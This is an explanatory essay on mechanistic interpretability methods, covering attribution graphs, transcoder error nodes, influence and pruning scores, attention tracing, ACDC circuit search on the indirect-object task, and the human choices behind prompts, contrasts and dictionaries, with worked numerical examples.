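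Suppose an MLP's real output is 5 at some point and the transcoder predicts 4. Adding a correction of 1 restores the 5. On another prompt, the real output might be 3 and the prediction 3.5, so adding the same correction would give 4.5 instead of 3. This is why, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes, the local replacement model behaves identically to the original only on the prompt it was made for. The corrections guarantee the match on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

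An attention head has a query-key (QK) part, which determines where it attends, and an output-value (OV) part, which determines what information it moves. Freezing the attention patterns removes the QK part from the calculation but keeps the OV part, which is already linear.

### Nodes and edges

The graph has four types of nodes: the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the corrections (called error nodes), and the logits of likely next tokens. A feature that is active at three tokens appears as three nodes. The edge weight $A_{s \to t} = a_s w_{s \to t}$ from the first section can now be written out in full:

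$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} (\mathbf{d}_s^{\ell})^\top J_{\ell \to t}\, \mathbf{e}_t$$

Here $\ell_s$ and $\ell_t$ are the layers of the two features, $\mathbf{d}_s^{\ell}$ is the vector that feature $s$ writes at layer $\ell$, and $\mathbf{e}_t$ is the encoder vector of feature $t$. The matrix $J_{\ell \to t}$ adds up all the linear routes from layer $\ell$ to feature $t$. Each step of a route either stays in the residual stream or goes through an attention head, which multiplies by the head's attention weight and OV matrix.

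For example, a source feature with activation 2 might affect a target feature at the same token by two routes. The first is directly through the residual stream, where the vector the source writes and the vector the target reads have a dot product of 0.3. The second is through a head that attends from this token to itself with weight 0.5, and the dot product after applying the head's OV matrix to the source's vector is 0.8. The linear weight is $0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.7$, and multiplying it by the source's activation gives an edge of 1.4. If the features were at different tokens, only the route through attention would remain.

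A feature's incoming edges add up to its value before the JumpReLU threshold is applied, so the graph is linear up to that threshold. For example, if a target feature's total is 2.0 and its threshold is 1.0, removing a source that contributes 1.4 leaves 0.6, which is below the threshold, so the target switches off.

The program needs one backward pass through the model for each target node. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), an open-source library for this procedure, works on models with up to 14 billion parameters. The user supplies a prompt, and the library traces back from the ten most likely next tokens, or from fewer if they cover 95% of the probability. The user doesn't have to define a task or know the right answer, whereas earlier tools also required a dataset and a measure of success.

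The target can be any single number. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses the same construction to trace back from the score of a concept probe. The arithmetic still works if codes replace the words, although someone had to define the concept to train the probe. Nothing in the construction is specific to language, and *DifFRACT* (2026) applies it to an image generator, where each graph explains one feature at one position and one generation step.

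### Adding up indirect influence

A feature may affect the output mostly through other features, so its direct edge to the output can be misleading. To include the indirect routes, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges so that the inputs to each node sum to 1. They put the results in a matrix $A$, with a row for each target and a column for each source. The strength of a path is the product of its edges. $A^2$ contains the total strength of all two-step paths, $A^3$ that of all three-step paths, and so on, which gives the influence matrix

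$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The series ends after finitely many terms because the edges never run in a circle.

Consider a graph with one token, two features and one output. Feature 1 gets all its input from the token. Feature 2 gets 0.75 of its input from feature 1 and 0.25 from the token. The output gets 0.2 from feature 1 and 0.8 from feature 2. In the order token, feature 1, feature 2, output:

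$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.25 & 0.75 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.2 & 0.8 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0.75 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0.8 & 0.8 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The bottom row of $B$ gives each node's total influence on the output. For feature 1 this is $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.75 = 0.8$, the same as for feature 2, even though feature 1's direct edge to the output is only a quarter as large.

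Taking absolute values discards the direction of an effect. If feature 1's direct edge lowered the output instead of raising it, the feature's influence would still be 0.8, but its two routes would partly cancel, leaving a net effect of $0.6 - 0.2 = 0.4$. Influence is a reasonable way to decide which nodes to keep, but finding out what a node does to the output requires the signed edges.

### Pruning the graph and scoring what remains

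Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To prune it, Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes by their influence on the output and keep the top ones that together account for about 80% of the total influence. They then do the same for the edges, with a threshold of about 98%. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges.

They measure the loss with two scores, which they also use on unpruned graphs. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes. The completeness score is the share of nodes' immediate inputs that comes from features and tokens, with each node weighted by its influence on the output. It gives partial credit when only an early part of a path is missing.

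Suppose 0.3 of feature 1's input in the example comes from an error node and 0.7 from the token. The error node then has an influence of $0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.24$ on the output, and the replacement score is 0.76. Feature 1 is the only node with input from an error node, so the completeness score, with weights of 0.8 for each feature and 1 for the output, is $(0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.8 + 1)/2.6$, or about 0.91.

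When scoring a pruned graph, the researchers count the discarded nodes as errors. For the acronym of a fictional "International Advanced Security Group", they report:

| Share of influence kept | Completeness | Nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.87 | 236 |
| 0.90 | 0.83 | 137 |
| 0.80 (default) | 0.70 | 55 |
| 0.70 | 0.58 | 27 |

Pruning the graph from 236 nodes to 55 removes more than three quarters of them and lowers completeness by 0.17. A program can do this pruning from the edge weights. Ameisen and colleagues say they chose the thresholds by hand, partly to keep the graph manageable for people. A program that used the graph only to predict experiments would have less reason to prune it so heavily.

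The scores also help researchers choose between transcoders. On a sentence from a patent document, a cross-layer transcoder had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. Separate transcoders for each layer had almost the same completeness, 0.78, but a replacement score of only 0.37. One likely reason is that separate transcoders produce longer paths, with more points where errors can occur.

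*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports better scores on both measures for Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 36 layers. Its transcoder has a fixed total of 360 active features per token, which it can divide between layers during training. It assigns more to the middle layers, which are the hardest to reconstruct. With ten active features in every layer, more than 40% of the variance in layers 15 to 19 remained unexplained, compared with less than 4% in the last layer. The new method reduced the error in those middle layers by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points.

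A high score doesn't show that the graph is right. When Ameisen and colleagues gave the model "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the separate transcoders produced a path through seven Copenhagen features in a row. The cross-layer transcoder replaced these with features in the first layer, which makes the graph much easier to read. But the separate transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other across layers. If the original model does this too, the cross-layer graph leaves out part of how the model works without lowering either score.

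### Testing the graph on the original model

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many transcoder features are essentially neurons. It also argues that a replacement model should explain the behavior on its own, and that perturbing it should have the same effect as perturbing the original. Ameisen and colleagues call the second property mechanistic faithfulness.

Four numbers are enough to specify a perturbation. In an example from Hanna and colleagues, the user sets feature 3829 in layer 8 at position 3 to 5.0, and the library returns the new logits and feature strengths. Besides ablating features by setting them to zero, researchers often steer them by setting them to another value, such as a negative multiple of the original.

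Cross-layer features complicate this because each one writes to several layers. In the original model, the change at layer 2 may already cause part of the change at layer 3, so adding the feature's full effect at both would count that part twice. To avoid double counting, Ameisen and colleagues choose a range of layers, calculate the changed MLP outputs for that range in advance, and hold them fixed. The model runs normally after the range, except that its attention patterns stay frozen.

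Under these conditions, a direct edge is almost certain to pass the test. Suppose that in the graph, feature A excites feature B, B excites C, and C raises the probability of a token. Suppressing A will lower B because the experiment repeats nearly the same linear calculation that produced the edge. Measuring whether C and the token's probability also fall is more informative.

To test influence more broadly, the researchers ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts. They measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed using KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A feature's influence predicted the size of the change best, followed by its direct edge to the output and then its strength.

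For pairs of features, they also compared the earlier feature's influence on the later one in the graph with how much the later one changed when they ablated the earlier one. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated, averaged 0.72. The graph is therefore fairly good at identifying which features an ablation will affect most.

The rank correlation of 0.72 is less impressive than it looks. It ignores whether a feature went up or down, and it can be high even when the predicted sizes are wrong. It also includes pairs with direct edges, some of which were nearly certain to agree. A separate figure for pairs connected only through other features would be more informative.

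A stricter test perturbs the local replacement model and the original model in the same way and compares the changes in their activations. One layer later, the cosine similarity between the two changes was about 0.8 and the normalized squared error was about 0.4. At that cosine similarity, even a predicted change of the ideal size would have an error of $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$, so most of the error seems to come from the direction of the predicted change rather than its size.

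The errors grow from layer to layer. The direction gets gradually worse, and the size can become badly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect the frozen normalization is the cause, since the original model rescales a perturbed residual stream and the replacement model doesn't. Larger dictionaries reconstruct activations better but did slightly worse on direction and clearly worse on size, so improving the reconstruction doesn't necessarily make the mechanism more faithful.

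The case studies in the same work seem to conflict with this, since most of their interventions came out as the graph predicted, but those tests were easier to pass. The researchers usually perturbed a whole supernode, checked only whether other groups went up or down, and chose the range of layers with the largest effect. They also adjusted the strength. In the acronym example, reversing the supernode that promotes an A in second place, as in "DAG", had little effect on the output until they used five times the strength. Weak steering can miss a real effect, so adjusting the strength is a sensible way to explore, but it gives each hypothesis several chances to succeed.

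A program could avoid this by fixing the layers and the strength in advance and reporting every prediction, including those that failed. The test on pairs of features came close, because it used the same three-layer range throughout.

### What the graph leaves out

Error nodes have no incoming edges, so tracing stops when it reaches one. For the malware request with scrambled spelling, these nodes kept Ameisen and colleagues from tracing the features related to refusal back to the words that caused them.

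The graph also omits inactive features, even when their inactivity explains the model's behavior. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar people and things suppress "can't answer" features. To explain why the model made something up, a researcher may need to know why the "can't answer" features stayed off. The team found these features by comparing prompts about known and unknown names, which takes some knowledge of the world. The team also suggests a numerical method, which is to ablate active features and record which inactive ones switch on.

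The most serious gap is that the graphs don't explain attention. One prompt mentions visiting Aunt Sally and ends with "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The graph correctly connects the earlier "Sally" directly to the prediction "Sally", but this explains little because it leaves out why the model attended to that word. In a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph connects the letter B to the answer B without showing how the model selected that answer. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts where this gap made their graphs "essentially useless".

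### Tracing attention

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill in much of the missing part. Before the softmax, a head's score depends on the residual stream $\mathbf{x}_q$ at the token that is attending (the query) and $\mathbf{x}_k$ at the token it might attend to (the key). If an SAE writes each of these as a sum of features, the score splits into a term for every pair:

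$$\mathbf{x}_q^\top W_{QK}\, \mathbf{x}_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j\; \mathbf{v}_i^\top W_{QK}\, \mathbf{v}_j + \text{terms for biases and errors}$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the feature strengths at the query and the key, $\mathbf{v}_i$ and $\mathbf{v}_j$ are the features' decoder vectors, and $W_{QK}$ is the head's query-key matrix. If two features have strengths 2 and 3 and the product of their vectors through $W_{QK}$ is 0.5, the pair adds $2 \times 3 \times 0.5 = 3$ to the score. A program can calculate every pair's contribution and sort the contributions by size.

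Tracing a circuit also requires identifying which heads carried a given edge, and in a transcoder graph there are too many possible routes. With 12 heads per layer, an edge can go through one of the heads or stay in the residual stream at each layer. Over five layers, this gives $13^5 = 371{,}293$ routes, before counting the tokens a route might visit. Kamath and colleagues avoid the problem by training an SAE on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighboring layers. Each edge can then pass through at most one head, and its attention part is a simple sum over heads.

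This makes edges through the MLPs nonlinear, so they may describe the model only very close to the prompt being studied. The team also tried training features on the attention layers, which avoids long chains of heads too, but reconstruction errors then dominated the graphs.

In the Aunt Sally example, some heads copy information from the first "Aunt" to the "Sally" that follows it, which activates features for names of aunts and uncles. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers suppressed these features on the key side of the relevant heads, the model stopped predicting "Sally" and named generic aunts instead. They had to intervene on about 3% to 10% of all heads. Freezing the attention patterns of the other heads cut that number by more than half, probably because later heads would otherwise compensate.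 Tests that freeze attention can't reveal this compensation.

For the multiple-choice question, the method showed that features for a correct answer attract attention to the tokens of option B. Weakening these features on those tokens and adding them to another option changed the model's answer.

In one case, a model was asked whether a banana is yellow. It used some heads that attend when a color fits an object and others that attend when it doesn't. The eigenvalues of $W_{QK}$, which a program can calculate from the weights alone, tended to be positive for the heads that respond to a match and negative for those that respond to a mismatch. A program could look for this pattern in any model, but the researchers knew what it might indicate because they had already read the prompts and the features.

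Attention is still only partly explained. The scores of different tokens compete in the softmax, so a head may attend to one token because something lowered the score of another. Kamath and colleagues can calculate these negative contributions but still have to find the important ones by hand. For the question about World War II, error nodes also prevented them from tracing how the model recognized 1945 as correct.

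In 2026, Shu, Ge and colleagues, of the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University, proposed complete replacement models, which replace the attention layers as well as the MLPs. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* describes their graphs as having a new type of node for attention, and Neuronpedia's website can generate the graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. Replacing more of the model removes the gap by design, but more of the graph then depends on how well the substitutes imitate the original.

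Researchers can also change the language model itself. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains GPT-2 further so that most of its attention connections become zero. Across ten graphs, explaining 90% of the attribution took 16.1 times fewer pairs of tokens and 3.4 times fewer heads than in the ordinary GPT-2. The resulting circuit is easier to follow, but it belongs to the retrained model and may not be the one the original used.

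All of these methods would still work if words were replaced with codes, except for the step where someone decides what a pair of features has in common. Attention was missing from the early graphs because it was hard to calculate.

### Correct predictions and convincing stories

When researchers report that an intervention confirmed a graph, they may mean that the effect matched the graph's prediction or that it matched their verbal description of the circuit. Only the second comparison requires someone to understand the text.

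Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) present *ADAG*, an automated system for tracing and describing circuits. They set groups of neurons to zero while Llama 3.1 8B answered the question about Dallas. Zeroing one group lowered the probability of the top token from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised that of another token to 22.1%. A program can compare these figures with a prediction even if the codes K-0812 and K-3307 replace the two tokens. Someone who can read the tokens, "Austin" and "Oklahoma", can also tell that the group's label, "Dallas Texas", makes sense, because some probability moved from the capital of Texas to a neighboring state.

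A graph can be used to predict correctly which paths an intervention will weaken, even when an explanation of the model's resulting answers fails. In the sum 36 + 59, the graph from Ameisen and colleagues has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the result. Suppressing the last-digit features of either number weakened the last-digit path and left the size paths mostly intact, as predicted from the graph. Suppressing the features for the 6 changed the model's answer from 95 to 98. One possible explanation is that the model loses the 6 and adds the 9 to itself, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. If so, suppressing the 9 should give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

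A verbal interpretation can also correctly describe a change that a purely numerical report would miss. Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, in French, for the opposite of "petit" (small), and it correctly answered "grand". After they suppressed features for opposites in the relevant heads, "peu" (little) and "faible" (weak) became more likely answers. If the words were replaced with codes, a program could still report that one token became less likely and two others more likely, but recognizing the switch from opposites to near-synonyms would require knowledge of French.

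## Which human concepts enter before any feature is named?

Most circuit studies start with human choices. For example, before researchers could trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku finds the opposite of "petit", someone had to think of asking for an opposite. By the time a researcher labels the first feature, people have usually chosen the text for training the dictionary, the prompts to study, the output to explain, a contrasting prompt, and a measure of success. Researchers can automate several of these choices, but they then usually answer a less specific question.

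These choices are easy to overlook because the search for a circuit can be automated. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) says that ACDC, an automated method, rediscovered known circuits "without human intervention". That phrase is accurate only for the search itself, since people had written everything that went into it.

### A task about indirect objects

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, who receives the drink. The researchers called this task indirect object identification (IOI).

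They wrote 15 sentence templates, which a program filled with random names, places and objects. For contrast, they matched each sentence with a version containing three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to". The grammar is the same, but no name occurs twice and no single name is the obvious answer. They measured success as the logit of the indirect object minus the logit of the subject, here "Mary" minus "John". This difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences. A difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John", since $e^{3.56} \approx 35$.

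The contrast determines what an ablation removes. To test a circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output on the three-name sentences. Suppose a head writes three numbers. One is 1 when a name should come next, and another is 1 when a name has occurred twice. The last is 2 or −2, depending on which name is the answer, and averages out to 0 over many sentences. On a particular IOI sentence, the head writes (1, 1, 2). What remains after an ablation depends on the replacement:

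| Replacement | Output after ablation | Information removed |
|---|---|---|
| Average over two-name sentences | (1, 1, 0) | Which name is the answer |
| Average over three-name sentences | (1, 0, 0) | Which name is the answer, and that a name was repeated |
| Zero | (0, 0, 0) | Everything, including that a name should come next |

Wang and colleagues wanted the circuit to include the detection of the repeated name but not general grammar, so they averaged over the three-name sentences. They averaged separately for each template, because the same position can hold a verb in one template and a conjunction in another. The circuit they found has 26 attention heads and preserves 87% of the logit difference. In their account, it finds the names in the sentence, discards any that occur twice, and outputs the remaining one.

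Someone who didn't know what an indirect object is would struggle to write the prompts, the contrast or the measure. The templates need one person to give something to another. The contrast has to remove the clue to the answer while keeping the rest of the sentence, and the measure needs a right answer and a plausible wrong one. If codes replaced the words, someone could still copy the existing sentences but couldn't tell whether a new one belonged to the task.

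But the model's computation differs somewhat from the concept people used to set up the task. Wang and colleagues added a sentence that repeats the other name. In their example, John and Mary go to the store, the added sentence mentions that Mary had a good day, and John then gives someone a bottle of milk. Mary is still the indirect object, but the model ranked "John" above "Mary" 23% of the time, compared with less than 1% before. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the model almost never made this mistake. GPT-2 small therefore seems to rely heavily on which name was repeated, and less on who receives the milk. A programmer could write that rule in terms of token codes: of two similar tokens, predict the one that occurred only once.

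Researchers also pick tasks that suit their methods. Wang and colleagues chose IOI because it is linguistically meaningful and a simple algorithm can solve it. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it because the answer is a single token, the templates vary in controlled ways, and there are earlier circuits to compare with. As a result, the best-understood circuits are for behaviors that people can easily describe and score, and these behaviors may not be typical of what language models do.

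### What ACDC automates

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) divides circuit research into three steps. First, researchers choose a behavior, a dataset that shows it, and a metric. Second, they decide how finely to divide the model, for example into attention heads or individual neurons. Third, they run many experiments to remove every connection that isn't needed for the behavior. The paper's algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), automates only the third step.

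It starts at the output and works backward. For each edge, it replaces the value that passes along the edge with the value from the contrasting prompt. It removes the edge permanently if

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H_{\mathrm{new}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

where $G$ is the full model, $H$ is what remains of it so far, $H_{\mathrm{new}}$ is $H$ without the edge, and $\tau$ is a threshold that the researcher sets. Each KL divergence measures how far the reduced model's predictions are from those of the full model. Suppose the divergence is 0.20 before the removal and the threshold is 0.05. If it rises to 0.22, ACDC removes the edge. If it rises to 0.31, the edge stays.

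In another task, GPT-2 small has to continue "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. The contrasting sentences use a starting year that ends in 01, so almost any number is a valid continuation. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand.

The program works with token integers, so it would keep the same 68 edges if codes replaced the words. The search is a structural step, but someone who knew about years and wars had to decide what to search for.

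ACDC removes one human choice by using KL divergence instead of the logit difference. The logit difference requires someone to specify a right and a wrong answer for each sentence. KL divergence compares the predictions for the whole vocabulary, so a researcher can use it without knowing the right answer.

### How much the circuit depends on these choices

Conmy and colleagues checked ACDC against circuits that people had found earlier. They scored it by the area under the ROC curve, which is 1 if the search perfectly separates the edges in the earlier circuit from the rest, and about 0.5 for a random ranking. They also tried replacing KL divergence with a measure designed for each task, and the contrasting prompts with zeros. In the third task below, a small model documents a Python function and must supply the next parameter's name.

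| Measure | Removed edges replaced with | IOI | Years | Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | Values from contrasting prompts | 0.869 | 0.853 | 0.982 |
| Designed for the task | Values from contrasting prompts | 0.589 | 0.461 | 0.972 |
| KL divergence | Zeros | 0.539 | 0.701 | 0.906 |

On the first two tasks, KL divergence did much better than the human-designed measures, so less human input gave a better result. One problem with the logit difference is that a search to increase it discards heads in the IOI circuit that lower the score of the right name. Even with KL divergence, ACDC recovered these heads only at very small thresholds.

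The scores assume that the earlier circuits are correct, but what counts as correct depends on the ablation. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, demonstrate this with a tiny model compiled from a known program that computes what share of the characters so far are x's. One of the model's edges carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same in every prompt. Swapping in values from another prompt therefore changes nothing, and a search that does this drops the edge. A search that sets the edge to zero instead has to keep it, because zeroing destroys the position information. Conmy and colleagues had included this edge in the correct circuit but searched with values from other prompts, which made ACDC look worse than it was. Once Miller and colleagues matched the correct circuit to the ablation, ACDC and two other methods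 recovered it perfectly.

They also rescored the IOI circuit from Wang and colleagues. Its score ranged from below 0% to above 100%, depending on the method. Above 100%, the circuit ranks the right name over the wrong one by a wider margin than the full model does. For example, ablating edges instead of whole heads raised the score, and ablating at every token position lowered it.

Even the order of averaging changes the result. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two sentences, and the circuit has 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's average gives 89%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 138%.

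Most of these choices have little to do with human concepts. Choosing between edges and heads, for example, requires no knowledge of grammar. The replacement value is an exception because it affects what the task is. Miller and colleagues recommend zeros if the circuit is meant to include the decision to output a name, and averages if that decision is assumed.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about contrasting prompts in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. If the contrast replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the indirect object over a random name, which isn't the same as identifying it. To compare methods, they measure the gap between the circuit's behavior and the full model's over a range of circuit sizes, so 0 is the best score. On IOI with GPT-2 small, a common method scored 0.03 with hand-designed contrasts and 0.29 with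 averages. A method that uses no contrast scored 0.42, and random circuits scored 0.75.

These results seem to favor human-designed contrasts, but the benchmark also uses those contrasts for scoring, which Mueller and colleagues expected to help. They also trained a model to contain a known IOI circuit, which allows a fairer comparison. In that model, the averages recovered the circuit slightly better than the contrasts did (area under the ROC curve of 0.78 against 0.73), and the method without contrasts was close behind at 0.71. One artificial model is not much evidence, but it gives some reason to think that the human-designed contrast matters less for finding the circuit than the main scores suggest.

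Some improvements to the search need no knowledge of the text. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions both worked particularly well in a competition based on MIB.

The choice of measure also affects how good the model appears. GPT-2 small gives the indirect object a higher logit than the subject in 99.3% of the sentences from Wang and colleagues. Mueller and colleagues report 92% when the model has to generate the name itself, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* reports 79.7%. The sentences also differ, so the measure may explain only part of the gap.

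Other measures assume that the model uses a particular human method. For two-digit addition, MIB tests whether a model carries the one, as people do on paper. Researchers look for the activations that represent the carry and swap them between two sums. For example, 30 + 47 has no carry, so putting its carry activations into 17 + 25 should change the model's answer from 42 to 32. A method trained to find these activations achieved at most 65% on this test with Llama 3.1 8B and 35% with Gemma 2 2B. It may have missed the carry, or the models may not add this way. Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition circuit has separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum, which makes the second explanation plausible.

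### Matching words across prompts

Averaging over many prompts requires deciding which words correspond. Someone who studies the sentence about the war may want to include one about the Black Plague, but "Black Plague" takes up more tokens than "war", so everything after it shifts position. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) solves this by labeling stretches of text by role, such as "subject", and averaging within each role.

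A language model can write the labels, and the resulting circuits were about as faithful as those based on human labels. But the labeling still requires understanding the text. If the language model were given only codes, it would have to work out from how they are used that "war" and "Black Plague" play the same role.

The easiest way to avoid labels is to add up each edge's scores over all positions, but positive and negative scores can then cancel. If one edge scores 100 at one position and −100 at another, its total is 0, so it ranks below an edge that scores 2 at both. Haklay and colleagues found that this cancellation replaced 17.1% of the edges in the top 1% for GPT-2 small on IOI. Using different samples of sentences with the same method changed only 3.9%.

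### Choosing text for the dictionary

Circuits built from SAE or transcoder features also depend on the text someone chose for training the dictionary, because the loss is averaged over that text. Suppose a feature lowers the reconstruction error by 2 whenever it is active and adds 0.5 to the sparsity penalty, for a net reduction of 1.5. If it is active on one token in 1,000, it lowers the average loss by 0.0015. If it is active on one token in 100,000, the reduction is 100 times smaller. When the dictionary has limited room, training therefore tends to favor features that are common in the chosen text.

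SAEs trained on general text usually lack a good feature for refusals, possibly because refusals are common in conversations with an assistant but rare elsewhere. A researcher who wants to study refusals has to know this before training the SAE, because no later choice of prompt can make up for a missing feature.

A program could select text without anyone reading it, for instance by adding more of whatever the current dictionary reconstructs badly. This might add chats, if someone had included them in the larger collection, but it might also add corrupted files.

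### Contrasts for features that stay off

Comparing prompts can also reveal features that matter because they are inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found "can't answer" features this way, using prompts about known and unknown names. The prompts should differ in little besides how familiar the name is, so someone has to know which names are famous and suspect that fame matters.

A program could look for similar contrasts even if every word were replaced by a code. It could count how often each sequence of tokens occurs in a large collection of text, replace a common sequence with a rare one, and record which features switch on. But a prompt of ten tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 500,000 possible single-token changes, and many would change the meaning of the whole sentence. A researcher who knows about famous people can narrow this search to a few pairs.

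### Letting a program choose

Choosing which output to explain is probably the easiest choice to automate, and *circuit-tracer* already automates it by starting from the most likely next tokens. But this removes the comparison between two answers. If a component adds 3 to the logits of both "Mary" and "John", it helps explain the logit of "Mary" but not why the model prefers "Mary" to "John".

A program could instead compare the two most likely tokens, but the second may not be the interesting alternative. On IOI, the indirect object has an average probability of 49%. If "John" is 35 times less likely, its probability is about 1.4%. Other words share the remaining probability, roughly half, and one of them will often be more likely than "John".

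Attribution graphs also don't need a contrasting prompt, because each edge in effect compares a feature with the same feature switched off. The graph may therefore include more than the researcher wants to explain. In the acronym example, some of the features behind "DAG" represent being inside any acronym. Comparing the prompt with one for another acronym would probably have cancelled most of their effect.

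Prompts can be sampled at random. Ameisen and colleagues tested their replacement model on a random sample, leaving out predictions above 80% confidence because they considered these tokens "boring". A program can apply this limit to codes without a person judging each prompt, but a person still decided that easy predictions aren't interesting. Random sampling also produces many unrelated behaviors, while a circuit search such as ACDC needs several prompts that show the same behavior.

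*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) finds such groups automatically. For each next-token prediction, its method computes the gradient, a list of how much a small change in each of the model's weights would affect the loss. If the model uses different weights for two predictions, their gradients should overlap little, so the method groups predictions whose gradients have a high cosine similarity. For example, the gradients (3, 4, 0) and (6, 8, 0) have a similarity of 1, so they would be grouped together. Both have a similarity of 0 with (0, 0, 5), which would go into another group.

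Nobody has to define a task to group the predictions, and the groups would be the same if the text were replaced with codes. Many of the groups, though not all, showed a coherent behavior, but someone had to read the text to discover that. The method also assumes that each prediction depends on a single skill, which its inventors consider unrealistic. The groups only provide examples of a behavior, so finding the mechanism behind it requires a separate circuit search.

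*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks et al., 2024) extended the idea by grouping contexts according to their SAE features and then searching for a circuit in each group. This automates both the choice of behavior and the search. But the groups depend on the dictionary, so training the dictionary with a different seed or text could change which behaviors the method finds.

Much of the later work studies how models acquire skills during training, as *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) shows in its review of earlier research. The paper cites a finding by Kangaslahti and colleagues that a model's loss can fall abruptly on one group of examples while the average loss falls smoothly. A program could use such drops to choose which groups to trace, but it would then select behaviors the model learned suddenly, which might not be the ones people would choose.

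A language model could choose the task, the prompts and the contrast instead, but its choices would also depend on human concepts. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes a GPT-5 response that describes the main groups of heads in the IOI circuit and refers to published work on it, wrongly attributing that work to Anthropic. An agent that appears to discover this circuit may therefore be repeating what it learned from published papers.

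Random prompts, automatic targets and clustering all still rely on text that people wrote, which covers the situations people write about. If a model has an ability it uses only in very different situations, a random sample of that text will rarely show it, and clustering can't group examples that are missing from the sample.

Researchers can avoid this text by using random sequences of tokens. Wang and colleagues used them to check what some heads in the IOI circuit do. Two heads attended strongly to an earlier occurrence of the same token. Two others attended to the token that had followed the earlier occurrence and made the model more likely to predict it again. A program can generate such sequences and measure both effects without knowledge of human concepts. But random tokens mostly reveal behavior that depends on repetition and position. They would be unlikely to reveal the "can't answer"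 features, because a random sequence almost never contains a question about a person.

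## Can features be described and grouped without words?

For two-digit addition, a grid of numbers describes a feature better than words do. Addition is unusually easy because there are only 10,000 sums to check. In ordinary text, a program can still describe features by their weights and group features that behave alike. But people often group features to suit the claim they want to make, and programs have only partly reproduced those groups.

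### Addition as the best case

To study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=", Ameisen and colleagues gave it all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They plotted each feature's strength at the equals sign on a grid, with the first number on one axis and the second on the other. Diagonal lines mean the feature depends on the sum, and a regular lattice means it depends on something like the last digits. The grid describes the feature completely for these sums, but it doesn't show what the feature does in other text.

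The team's mistake described earlier, taking a "6 + 9" feature for a "sum ends in 5" feature, was visible in the grids. Counting the active squares would have separated the two, because a feature for sums ending in 5 should be active on 1,000 of the 10,000 sums, while a feature that needs one number ending in 6 and another ending in 9 can be active on at most 200. The text examples had also made it hard to tell apart features for approximate sizes at different scales. Some features seemed to respond to only a few inputs, but those inputs were just the ones common in the text.

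A short calculation explains why the model needs features like "6 + 9" at all. Before the threshold, a feature's value is a sum of contributions from its inputs. Write $p(x,y)$ for this value on the sum $x+y$. If the feature reads the two numbers separately, then

$$p(1,4) + p(2,3) = p(1,3) + p(2,4)$$

because both sides add up the same four contributions. Suppose the feature has a threshold of 1 and reaches 1.2 on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The left side is 2.4, so at least one value on the right is 1.2 or more, and the feature also responds to a sum that isn't 5. A feature therefore can't pick out all sums of 5 in a single step. The model needs intermediate features that respond to particular combinations of inputs, which Ameisen and colleagues call lookup table features.

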